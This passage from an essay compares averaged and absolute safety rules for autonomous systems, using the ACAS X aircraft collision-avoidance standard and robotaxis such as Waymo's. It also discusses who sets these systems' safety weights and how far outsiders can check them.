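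ALARP avoids the baseline problem and gets stricter as technology improves. Once a cheap detector is on the market, a robot without one is hard to defend. ALARP's weakness is that somebody has to put a value on harm, and the maker, who usually does the calculation, has an interest in the answer. With learned rules, the maker may also be unable to say how much risk another million training examples would remove. Rushby, who prefers a better aircraft to adaptive control, is in effect objecting to the second of the four points.

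### Averages or absolute rules

Both standards allow some failures. Oh and colleagues, like Wagner and colleagues, would rather define certain states that the system must never enter.

Averages can also hide who bears the risk. A fleet of robotaxis could have serious crashes half as often as human drivers and still pass every stopped school bus. Passengers and other motorists would be safer, but children would be at greater risk. The law doesn't allow this trade, and a driver with an otherwise perfect record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

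An absolute rule is much easier to enforce. A single video of a car passing a school bus's stop arm shows that the car broke the rule, whereas comparing fatal crash rates requires data from hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But for some tasks every policy has some chance of failing, and strict rules can forbid the safest action or leave a car standing still, as in the earlier examples of the coned-off lane and the parked van.

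It is probably best to use absolute rules for a short list of cases where the right action is clear and nearly always possible, and to judge the rest by averages. ACAS X does this by giving a second reversal an infinite penalty and a near-collision a large but finite one.

### Whose weights?

People find it hard to say how many needless alerts a near-collision is worth. In their 2010 study, Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested that people instead choose a level of safety and let the computer find the λ that produces it. Another technique is to calculate the weights from people's comparisons of possible outcomes.

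Katz and colleagues describe how the designers of ACAS X regularly presented safety and alerting figures to standards committees in the United States and Europe, whose members included regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. Others in the field often evaluated the system independently. The committees had to reach a consensus before aviation authorities could approve equipment based on the standard. Pilots therefore had a say in how many alerts they would receive, but passengers, who have the most to lose from a collision, are not on the list of members.

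The process is slow and suits a system that changes rarely and works the same way on every aircraft. Robotaxi companies in the United States choose their own weights and can change them with any release. The authorities mostly respond to what the cars then do. California's freeway ban, for example, came after repeated incidents. The ban has had a limited effect on Waymo, which told CBS News that it still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

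People outside the cars have less influence, and Waymo could decline the Austin school district's request. The published standard for ACAS X includes the decision logic as code, so an airline or a union can test how the system would behave in an encounter that worries it. Waymo has published nothing comparable about its planner, so the district can record what the cars have done but can't check what they will do after the next update.
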